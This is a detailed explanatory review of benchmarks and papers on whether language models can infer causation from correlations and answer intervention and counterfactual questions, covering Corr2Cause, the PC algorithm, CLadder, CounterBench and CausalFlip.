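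The evidence that GPT-5.2 is too cautious is weaker. On a set of counterfactual cases, it answered "conditional" 92% of the time, meaning the answer depended on facts missing from the scenario. In one case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The model had to judge the claim that the machine would have stayed silent if Bob had not pressed the button. GPT-5.2 replied that this depended on whether anything else, such as an internal timer, could have set off the beep. Chang accepts that the reply is "technically true" but marks it wrong, because people would normally assume the button caused the beep.

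In another example from the same paper, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Chang treats the equivalent claim as undecidable because the light might have had another cause or might already have been on. The two cases have the same structure, so GPT-5.2's reasoning about Bob would have been marked correct in Alice's case. Chang's breakdown of counterfactual errors also classes only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excess hedging, so the 92% is not an error rate.

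Labels can be just as contestable when the "right" answer is to reject a claim. In one case that Geng and colleagues describe, the claim is that Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s happened because the government printed money to cover its deficits. All six models they tested accepted this claim, but the benchmark counts it as invalid because it credits a single cause and offers no comparison with what other policies would have done. Striking a match is also one cause among several, though, and that case includes no comparison either. A model that accepted a claim whenever the effect would not have happened without the cause would probably accept both and lose a mark on the inflation, while requiring a complete explanation would lead it to reject both and lose a mark on the match.

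Chang acknowledges that causal ambiguity is subjective and that scores on the ambiguous cases measure agreement with the annotators' guidelines. Haiku's refusal to say that striking a match lights it is hard to defend under any sensible guideline. But the 60% figure depends on how many of its other rejections were equally clear errors, which this one example can't establish.

### Checking the answer against the working

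Models also fail to act on objections they have raised themselves. Geng and colleagues gave five models 1,000 cases with traps. The models named the trap in 77% to 91% of the cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then ignored it in their final answer. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o agreed that national wealth drives both, yet concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". That conclusion is correct if "relationship" means a correlation, so some of the answers counted as ignoring the trap may just be loosely worded. The results also depend on the cases used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored a trap it had named in 55% of these cases, but on another set of 1,360 cases, where the causal claim was always wrong, it accepted the claim only 1.5% of the time.

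Chang proposes a procedure called the recursive causal audit, which compares a model's answer with the model's own working:

1. The model answers the question and shows its working.
2. A judge, which is also a language model, checks whether the working is consistent and whether the final label follows from it. The judge doesn't have the answer key.
3. If the answer fails the check, the model receives its old answer and the judge's criticism and tries again. New instructions tell it to be highly sceptical and to ignore the user's hints, and further failures lead to stricter requirements for how it sets out its working.
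4. If no attempt passes within a fixed budget, the procedure returns the best one.

The detailed results are for arithmetic, where Chang planted a wrong answer in the prompts for 500 school mathematics problems. Without the audit, the strongest model adopted the planted answer 11.4% of the time, and three existing methods of self-correction reduced this only to between 7.8% and 9.1%. With the audit, the model never adopted it, and its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 90.5%. (One version of the paper credits these figures to GPT-5.2 and another to GPT-5.1.) The audit also made the model less likely to accept a planted answer that was correct, which it did 88% of the time, compared with 100% without the audit.

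The perfect result against wrong hints did not hold in every setup. When GPT-3.5 served as both the answering model and a separate judge, it still adopted 24.4% of the planted answers. On 100 harder problems, the strongest model adopted 3% to 4% of the planted answers with the audit and 8% without it. Part of the improvement may also come from an instruction to ignore the user's hints rather than from the judge's checks.

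Chang presents the audit's effect on causal cases only in a chart. With the audit, the models accept more valid counterfactual claims and reject more invalid ones, and GPT-5.2 answers "conditional" less often. It is unclear why the judge's check would have this effect. GPT-5.2's answer about Bob follows from its reasoning, since nobody can be certain that the button caused the beep if a timer might have. Haiku's answer about the match also follows from its reasoning, which applies too strict a standard for what counts as a cause. A judge that checked only for consistency should pass both answers. If the audit changed answers like these, the cause was probably the required format or the instructions for new attempts.

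## Can models work out which causal claims follow from a set of correlations?

Cases like the struck match are hard to mark because people can disagree about what counts as a cause. Formal puzzles avoid this problem by listing exactly which variables correlate and which are independent, so a proof can settle which causal claims follow. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 such puzzles. It isolates causal inference by using letters for the variables, so causal knowledge doesn't help, and by asking for a "yes" or "no" answer, so causal wording hardly matters.

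### How a graph becomes a question

A program generated the puzzles, which have between two and six variables, as follows:

1. List every causal graph with the given number of variables, dropping any that differ only in their labels.
2. Derive from each graph which variables correlate and which are independent. Two variables can also be independent given a third. "A is independent of B given C" means that, among cases with the same value of C, knowing A says nothing about B.
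3. Sort the graphs into Markov equivalence classes, so that all the graphs in a class imply the same independences.
4. Write out the correlations and independences in English, and add a causal claim about two of the variables. The claim may be that one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or that the two have a common cause or a common effect.
5. Label the claim valid if it is true in every graph in the class, and invalid otherwise.

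The last rule is strict because the evidence doesn't establish a claim if even one graph that fits it makes the claim false.

Suppose that A and B are independent, and that each correlates with C. No arrow joins A and B, since an arrow would make them correlate. An arrow must join A and C, because otherwise they could correlate only by way of B, which is independent of A. The same reasoning applies to B and C. That leaves four graphs:

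| Graph | A and B overall | A and B given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C ← B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C → B | correlated | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | correlated |

Only the last graph, in which C is a collider, fits the evidence. The claim "A directly causes C" is therefore valid, even though the evidence includes no experiment.

Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent given B. The arrows must then link only A with B and B with C. The collider A → B ← C does not fit, because it would make A and C independent overall. The other three graphs, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, all fit. A causes B in the first but not in the other two, so "A causes B" is invalid, and so is "B causes A". The label "invalid" therefore covers claims that could be true, such as these two, as well as claims that the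 evidence refutes, such as "A directly causes C".

The seaside records from the first section have this second pattern, with heat in the place of B. One of the three graphs that fit the records runs from ice cream sales to heat to drownings. It would mean that ice cream sales make the town hotter, and we can rule that out only by using what we know about weather.

Valid claims are rare in small puzzles. There are none with two variables, because a correlation doesn't show the direction of causation. Of the 90 claims about three variables, only three are valid: A causes C, B causes C, and A and B have a common effect. All three come from the collider pattern.

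### The assumption of no hidden causes

Each puzzle begins by describing "a closed system" of variables, which means that no unlisted variable is a common cause of two listed ones. Without this assumption, the first answer above fails. Suppose a hidden variable H causes both A and C, while B causes C:

A ← H → C ← B.

A and C correlate because of H, and B and C correlate because B causes C. A and B are independent because the only route between them runs through the collider C. The evidence is the same as before, but A has no effect on C. The weaker conclusion that C does not cause A still follows, because if C caused A, B would also correlate with A.

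The proofs also assume that effects never cancel out exactly. If A raised B directly and lowered it by the same amount through C, A and B would look independent even though A causes B. Exact cancellation is unlikely, whereas hidden common causes are widespread in real data.

The puzzles assume a closed system, in which no outside variable affects two of the listed ones, but this assumption is easy to lose when a puzzle is rewritten as a story. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write such stories, and one of the two they print concerns junk food, television and obesity. Junk food and television each correlate with obesity but are independent of each other, so the answer key lists junk food as a direct cause of obesity. But nothing in the story rules out outside causes. Stress, for example, might make people eat junk food and also gain weight for other reasons. A model that correctly raised this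 objection would be marked wrong.

The other story does describe a closed system of ice-cream sales and swimming-pool attendance, but it then attributes their correlation to hot weather, a third variable that the system excludes. The label "invalid" is still correct, because either variable could cause the other.

### The PC algorithm

Six variables allow 5,984 distinct graphs, too many to check by hand. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class without listing every graph. Adding a variable D to the first example shows how it works. D correlates with A, B and C, but it is independent of A given C, and of B given C.

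1. **Connect everything.** Draw a line without an arrowhead between every pair: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
2. **Remove lines.** Delete the line between any two variables that are independent, either overall or given others. This removes A–B, A–D and B–D, and leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
3. **Find the colliders.** Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If they were independent without holding that neighbour fixed, it is a collider. A and B were independent overall, so the arrows run A → C ← B. A and D were independent only given C, so C is not a collider between them.
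4. **Orient what else follows.** The line C–D has no direction yet. An arrow from D to C would make C a collider between A and D, which step 3 ruled out. The arrow must therefore run C → D.
5. **Check the claim.** Only one graph remains, so "C directly causes D" and "A causes D indirectly" are both valid.

Nobody could tell whether C causes D or D causes C from their correlation alone, but the relations with A settle the direction. In the example where A and C are independent given B, the algorithm finds no collider and correctly leaves two lines without arrowheads. A model has to recognise that a line without an arrowhead does not establish the direction of causation.

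### Results from 2023

Jin and colleagues tested seventeen models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The prompt told the conversational models to answer only "Yes" or "No", which left no room for written working. The main score was F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the claims a model accepts that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid claims that it accepts (the same thing as sensitivity). F1 is their harmonic mean:

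F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 29.1. Random guessing scored 20.4, and the best model, a small one called BART MNLI, scored 33.4.

GPT-4 judged 64.6% of the claims correctly. But only 15.2% of the claims were valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 84.8%. Jin and colleagues preferred F1 to accuracy because such a model would have an F1 of zero.

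F1 has the opposite weakness, because a model that always answers "valid" scores 26.4, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.2%. GPT-3 Curie did this and outscored GPT-3.5, which got 21.7. GPT-4 scored less than three points higher than a model that accepts everything. The published random baseline also looks too low, because it accepted only 31% of the valid claims. Flipping a fair coin would mean accepting half of them and scoring about 23.

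The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of claims of each kind that GPT-4 accepted, out of the 2,246 in the original test set:

| Claim | Number in test | Valid | Accepted by GPT-4 | Accepted and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable directly causes the other | 750 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| One variable indirectly causes the other | 750 | 61 | 130 | 27 |
| The two have a common effect | 373 | 121 | 328 | 99 |
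| The two have a common cause | 373 | 37 | 321 | 37 |
| All claims | 2,246 | 342 | 779 | 163 |

GPT-4 labelled 779 claims as valid, more than twice the number that were, and 616 of the 779 were invalid. It never accepted a claim that one variable directly causes another, even in the 123 cases where the evidence proves it. Of the 616 wrongly accepted claims, 513 were about a common cause or a common effect. The other 103 were about indirect causes, and only these resemble the familiar error of concluding from a correlation that X causes Y.

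GPT-4 may have learned from its training text that a correlation doesn't prove causation and that some third variable usually explains it, and applied that lesson to every puzzle, but the results can't confirm this. Some of the errors may also come from a difference in definitions. Jin and colleagues define a common cause as a *direct* cause of both variables, but the question doesn't include this definition, and most people would also count an indirect cause.

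A longer prompt described GPT-3.5 as an expert on causal inference, gave two examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It raised F1 from 21.7 to 25.4, but mostly because the model accepted more claims. Recall rose from 28% to 48%, precision stayed at about 17%, and accuracy fell from 69% to 52%.

### Fine-tuned models

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 200,000 of the puzzles, after which several scored above 90. They then changed the test in two ways without retraining. One version reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects". The other renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Neither change affects the logic, but the scores fell sharply:

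| F1 after fine-tuning | Original test | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 31.7 |

The fine-tuned models had evidently relied on surface features of the text. Phrases such as "a cause for" appeared far more often in invalid claims than in valid ones, so a model could get many answers right without reading the correlations. Other causal benchmarks have similar shortcuts. But all of the scores in the table remain above the 26.4 a model would get by accepting every claim, most by a wide margin. With renamed variables, RoBERTa's F1 was still about 74 on direct causes but fell to 45 and 29 on the two kinds of indirect claim.

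### Giving the model the algorithm

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried prompting instead of fine-tuning. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, they split the PC algorithm into eight questions, a method they call PC-SubQ. The model answers one question at a time, after seeing worked examples of that step, and each answer goes into a later prompt. PC-SubQ raised the F1 of PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64, and reached 88.7% accuracy. It also gave the highest F1 for the four other models they tested.

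Renaming the variables in the instructions and examples so that they no longer matched the test did not lower PaLM 2's score, and rewording the instructions and examples lowered it only slightly. Accuracy was close to 100% for puzzles with two to four variables and lower for five or six. The high accuracy on small puzzles is weak evidence that PaLM 2 can recognise valid claims, because the test had no valid claims with two or four variables.

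Reasoning models did better still. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 a single prompt that listed the steps of the PC algorithm. They then tried a pipeline of four prompts, which had the model remove lines, identify colliders, direct the remaining lines and judge the claim. The last column of the table shows the number of claims a model accepted divided by the number of valid claims, which equals recall divided by precision. A value above 1 means the model accepted more claims than were valid.

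| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question (2023) | 20.9% | 47.7% | 29.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, one prompt | 33.8% | 86.5% | 48.6 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53.3% | 81.8% | 64.6 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70.2% | 62.8% | 66.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, four prompts | 55.9% | 78.6% | 65.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73.4% | 87.7% | 79.8 | 1.2 |
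| o3-mini, four prompts | 90.9% | 77.8% | 83.8 | 0.9 |

In tests with four prompts, about one in eleven of the claims that o3-mini accepted did not follow from the correlations, compared with about four in five for GPT-4. o3-mini rejected valid claims more often than it accepted invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1 still accepted too many claims, though far fewer than its 70B version, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

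In the pipeline, o3-mini and the full DeepSeek-R1 were nearly perfect at removing lines and finding colliders. Their F1 scores fell to 95 and 90 when they oriented the remaining lines, and to 84 and 80 when they judged the claim. Some of the last drop comes from earlier errors in the graph. But the final step also requires checking whether the claim holds in every graph that is still possible, which separates a proven claim from one that the correlations leave open.

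One of Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's prompts tells the model that it is an expert on the PC algorithm and which steps to follow, so it is hard to accept their description of the results as the models' "native" ability. They did not publish results for questions asked without these instructions. The rise from 29 to 66 since GPT-4 therefore combines the effects of at least three changes: a newer model, room to write out its reasoning, and a supplied procedure. The test also changed slightly, because Jin and colleagues had by then removed duplicate questions.

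Some of the improvement must come from the models, because with the same prompt the smaller DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.6 and the full one scored 64.6. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 was made from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, and comparing the two suggests what written working adds. On about 100 puzzles where Llama made a mistake in removing lines, the smaller DeepSeek-R1 made none. Llama often kept a line unless the puzzle gave several independence statements about the pair, although one is enough to remove it. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 rechecked each pair and corrected itself. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes only puzzles that Llama got wrong.

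The way the procedure is presented matters too. For all five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tested, the eight questions worked better than telling the model to use the PC algorithm. Using four prompts instead of one with the same steps raised the scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 15 to 18 points. The four prompts gave more detailed instructions, but they also led the models to write about three times as much text, so either could explain the gain. Isolating the effect of the procedure would require testing o3-mini on the plain question with room to reason before answering, and GPT-4 on the prompt with the algorithm.

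The distinction matters in practice because people who ask why sales fell don't include an algorithm in the question. A developer could supply one, or let the model call a program that runs the PC algorithm without errors. The model would then only have to translate the problem correctly, which includes determining whether the system is really closed.

### Evidence on models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published Corr2Cause scores for the leading commercial models of 2026. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from tests of several open models. When asked directly, GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 and Qwen3.5-122B scored 30.1, hardly better than GPT-4 in 2023. Roy and Parbhoo then used a program that keeps a list of candidate graphs and repeatedly asks the model whether one variable would change if somebody set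 another. After each answer, the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with it. GLM-5.1 scored 93.2 with this method.

Neither result is reliable. GLM-5.1's accuracy on the direct question was only 37.5%, even though it is a reasoning model and ran with its thinking mode on. Always answering "invalid" would score more than twice as high. The paper also reports two different accuracies for GLM-5.1 with the program, 97.1% and 94.1%. It describes a test set of 7,524 puzzles, but the published test set has 1,162, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable puzzles in the training set. A second benchmark in the paper, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

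The theory also contains a mistake. Roy and Parbhoo argue that fine-tuning and preference training can't teach a model to separate graphs whose descriptions are almost identical. Their example is the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C. These graphs are Markov equivalent, but Roy and Parbhoo say they aren't and that they need opposite labels. Both graphs produce the same puzzle, and the right answer is that the direction between A and B is undetermined. Asking the model what would happen if somebody set A doesn't help, because the puzzle doesn't contain the answer. If the model settles on the chain anyway, it will accept "A causes B", which the benchmark correctly labels invalid.

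Training on a wider range of causal problems may avoid the narrow learning that Jin and colleagues found. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 66,603 problems written as symbols, computer code and stories. On seven outside benchmarks, including Corr2Cause, these models did 8.1% better on average than models trained on other causal datasets. That average doesn't show how much they improved on Corr2Cause alone.

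Dai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on their own problems. It correctly answered only 36% of 100 questions about independence in a given graph, compared with 81% for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. These appear to be yes-or-no questions. If they are, and the set is balanced, guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that the model systematically misread the questions or gave answers in the wrong format.

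Models look much stronger when the variables have names. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of eight variables, such as smoking and lung disease, directly cause which others. GPT-5.2 scored close to 100%, while most of the others claimed too many links. But the prompts gave names and descriptions instead of correlations, and the causal graph is a standard example that the models may have seen in training, so the test mainly measures causal knowledge. Some of the extra links also reflected real but indirect causes. For example, several weaker models drew an arrow from smoking straight to breathlessness, which smoking causes only through disease in this graph.

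## Do high scores on questions about interventions and counterfactuals show causal reasoning?

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Other benchmarks supply the causal graph and include questions about what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if something had been different. The best known is CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023), and recent models answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores are probably due to patterns in the questions, which are written by a program.

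### From a causal graph to a yes-or-no question

CLadder is a program that generates questions. It picks a question type, a causal graph and a set of probabilities, and computes the answer from them. It then writes a short story that describes the graph, lists the probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question. The ten question types cover all three of Pearl's levels. Researchers can generate new questions, which a model can't have memorised word for word.

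An invented intervention question in this style concerns farms. Soil quality affects both whether farmers use a fertiliser and whether the harvest is good, and the fertiliser also affects the harvest. Nothing else matters. Half of the farms have poor soil and half have rich soil. Farmers use the fertiliser on 80% of the poor-soil farms and 20% of the rich-soil farms. The chances of a good harvest are:

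| | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Poor soil | 20% | 40% |
| Rich soil | 70% | 80% |

Would making every farmer use the fertiliser increase the chance of a good harvest? Soil quality is a confounder, so the calculation adjusts for it, as with the weather in the seaside records:

P(good harvest | do(fertiliser)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

P(good harvest | do(no fertiliser)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%

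The answer is "yes", even though farms that use the fertiliser have good harvests less often than farms that don't. Of the farms that use it, 80% have poor soil, so 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% of them have good harvests. Only 20% of the other farms have poor soil, so 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60% of them have good harvests. A model that mistook the correlation for the causal effect would answer "no", so this question can detect that mistake.

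Some of CLadder's counterfactual questions follow fixed rules without probabilities, like Pearl's question about the two riflemen. Others ask about the effect of a treatment on those who received it. On the farms that did use the fertiliser, 48% of harvests were good. Without it, the figure would have been 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, so the fertiliser raised their chances by 18 points. (Clarke and colleagues class this type as an intervention question, although it asks what would have happened otherwise.)

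### Scores since 2023

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to models released over several years. Guessing would score about 50%.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

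Models have improved even when they answer without writing out their reasoning, but none scored above 90% until they could reason before answering. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 15 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Accuracy varies widely between question types. GPT-4 got 98.5% of the questions about average effects right, such as the fertiliser question. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got 87.6% of them right, although it scored only 52.1% overall. Adjusting for a confounder without written working should be hard for a model of that size, which suggests that most questions about average effects don't require this adjustment.

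### Patterns that give the answer away

Many of the average-effect questions give the chance of an outcome without some treatment, then the chance with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is enough to answer nearly all of these questions. The same comparison works for most questions about the effect on those treated.

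Comparing observed rates is a shortcut for some causal graphs and the correct method for others. If X and Y have no confounder, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), so the comparison is correct. A model that treats every correlation as an effect would then give the same answer as one that checks the graph first. Even a high score on such questions can't show whether a model confuses correlation with causation.

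Comparing the first two probabilities also works on some questions that list as many as seven. The fertiliser question lists seven, and if the first two were the 20% and 40% for poor soil, a model could answer "yes" from those alone. Both numbers describe farms with the same soil, so the model wouldn't be making the usual mistake of confusing correlation with causation. But the method ignores half of the farms, and it would fail if the fertiliser did enough harm on rich soil.

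For questions about collider bias, the program doesn't use the graph or the numbers at all. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether the variable does *not* affect the other. These answers are correct, because selecting on a common effect creates a correlation between two variables without making one affect the other. But a model could answer all these questions correctly just by checking for the word "not".

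To find out how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of each question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, some comparisons and products of these, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appeared. None of these inputs describes the causal graph, but the forest got 86.8% right on questions it hadn't trained on, more than any language model with reasoning off.

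A high score on CLadder is therefore not enough to show causal reasoning. It doesn't follow that language models use the same patterns, and the results by question type suggest that they often don't:

| | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
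| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Whether to adjust for a third variable | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The forest does no better than chance on counterfactuals with fixed rules, so its features can't explain why the language models get over 93% of them right. By contrast, collider bias questions should be the easiest of all for a model that had learned the program's patterns, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30% of them and GPT-5.2 missed 41%, both with reasoning on.

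The last row bears most directly on the confusion of correlation with causation. These questions ask whether to examine a relationship overall or separately for each value of a third variable. GPT-4o got 35% of them right, so it usually chose the wrong method, while the reasoning models got 92% to 93%. This is evidence that newer models can identify when a raw correlation needs correcting. But the set has only 74 such questions, and each one lists both methods, which an everyday question wouldn't.

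### What happens when parts of the question are missing

Clarke and colleagues next deleted the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both from the questions. Five frontier models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The correct method depends on the graph, so the researchers infer that the models weren't using that method.

However, a model can often reconstruct the graph from the rest of the question. In the fertiliser question, the probabilities still list poor and rich soil separately, and anyone who knows farming would guess that soil affects the harvest. In a question with only two probabilities, there is no third variable to adjust for, so comparing the two is a sensible default. A model that reasoned well might therefore also lose only a few points.

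Changing the graph would be a better test than deleting it. The same numbers could describe heavy and light weeds instead of poor and rich soil. If the fertiliser made the weeds grow, the overall comparison would be the right one, as with the crowded beaches in the seaside example. The correct answer would then change from "yes" to "no", so a model that ignored the graph would get one of the two versions wrong.

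In a harsher experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, when they had expected it to drop to 50%. That expectation is too low if some useful information remains. Suppose a question says that 80% of patients recover with a treatment, and the rate without it is missing. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the missing rate is below 80% four times in five, so "yes, the treatment helps" is a good guess. In general, if the remaining rate is p, the better guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and

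average of max(p, 1 − p) over all p from 0 to 1 = 3/4.

Perfectly rational guessing would thus score 75% on such questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. CLadder doesn't draw its probabilities evenly, so the true figure will differ from 75%, but it won't be 50%.

This argument doesn't apply when all the probabilities are removed. A model could then use general knowledge, such as that fertiliser usually helps. Clarke and colleagues generated their questions with settings labelled "common", and if the effects in those stories usually run in the expected direction, general knowledge would do better than chance. Questions about collider bias never need a number, but they make up only 4% of the set and could raise the score by about two points at most. Because the models had to answer "yes" or "no", the results don't show whether an answer was a reasonable guess or a pattern learned in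 training. With a third option, "cannot be determined", the experiment would also have measured causal caution.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) altered CLadder questions using a program that translates a question into code, changes the code, runs it to get the new answer and translates the change back into English. When the program added an assumption that overrode one of the stated values, accuracy fell by about 20% for the best models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced accuracy less. A model that merely recognised familiar questions would show this drop, but a model that reasons might show it too, because it could make more mistakes on a longer problem. For school mathematics, Xu and colleagues could rule out length as the main cause, because altered problems with three steps were harder than original problems with seven. They did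 not report the same check for CLadder, and the models they tested predate those that now score above 90%.

A single word can also change whether a model answers correctly. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all of 100 attempts, but almost never after Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even before any change to the wording. A sound method would not depend on such a word. But these questions ask only how likely something is overall, which requires arithmetic rather than causal inference, and the model apparently answered with reasoning off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of this type right, so there can't have been many questions it nearly always missed.

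### Have the models seen CLadder in training?

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material or something close to it. Freshly generated questions prevent a model from recalling answers, but it may still have learned the patterns of the program that generates them from older questions. Clarke and colleagues showed that models learn such patterns easily. Four open models that had probably seen little or nothing of the CLadder benchmark scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000, all four exceeded 94%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion, which is more consistent with learning simple patterns than with learning causal inference.

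Researchers can only infer that the commercial models were exposed to CLadder, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. CLadder has been public since 2023, and many websites hold copies. Clarke and colleagues call exposure likely but don't show it for any particular model. The most direct evidence they mention comes from Maasch and colleagues, who noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style unprompted.

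Two results count against exposure as the whole explanation. CLadder's published "hard" set uses the same stories as the "easy" set but reverses the direction of the effects. A model that had learned the usual direction for each story would do badly on one of the sets, but GPT-5.5 scored 94% on both. GPT-5.2 also scored 15 points higher with reasoning on than with it off, though its training data was the same in both settings. Familiarity with the format may help a model that reasons, but it can't explain that difference by itself.

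### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

CounterBench is a set of counterfactual questions with abstract or nonsensical variable names. It resembles CLadder in design and phrasing, so a model that solves CLadder by reasoning should also do well on CounterBench. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest, which had learned from CLadder's surface features, scored 79.1%.

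Most of the commercial models answered with reasoning off, and the prompt asked all of them for a single word, so their scores are weak evidence about models that need to write out their working. The more important results come from the two models run with medium reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%, both close to chance, although each had answered over 93% of CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules correctly. This drop is larger than one would expect from a change of names and phrasing. The models may be unable to apply the method elsewhere, but they would also score about 50% if they misread the question format or always gave the same answer.

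The CounterBench paper also reported that most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did poorly. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, reached 93% with a structured procedure, nearly 20% better than with other ways of prompting it, so it must have scored well above chance with those too. It would be strange if GPT-5.5, reasoning at length, could only guess at questions that a much older model can mostly answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six newer models on CounterBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first, though its rank doesn't show whether it beat chance. It came only fourth on the paper's own test of open-ended "what if" questions, so a lead on one counterfactual benchmark needn't carry over to another.

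The CounterBench results are also a problem for the contamination argument. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions, and the models then scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, so some of what they learned evidently carried over. If GPT-5.5 had picked up the same patterns from CLadder, it should have beaten chance as well. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the features that carried over for the forest and the fine-tuned models. The frontier models may have learned narrower patterns that work only on CLadder, or the one-word prompt may have spoiled the comparison. Publishing the models' written working on a sample of CounterBench questions would help decide between these explanations.

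### CausalFlip: similar questions with opposite answers

Some researchers have tried to build tests that punish shortcuts. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, wrote pairs of questions about the same three events. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

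One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that answers by resemblance to questions it has seen will repeat the answer it learned for the first question and get the second wrong. Other pairs reverse the structure to stop a model from learning that the first form always means "no". For example, typing practice does improve typing speed during a city's budget week, and the budget week causes neither.

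The benchmark has separate parts for confounders, colliders and chains (where one event affects another only through a third event). Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. The first trained it only on the answers. The second also trained it on written reasoning steps that describe the causal structure. The third gradually stopped requiring it to reproduce those steps.

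| | No fine-tuning | Answers only | With reasoning steps | Steps gradually dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Collider | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues take the low scores in the second column as evidence that the model matched questions by meaning. But a model that only matched questions by meaning would repeat the training answer every time and score close to 0%. The model fine-tuned only on answers scored about the same as it had without fine-tuning, so the trap seems to have had little effect on it.

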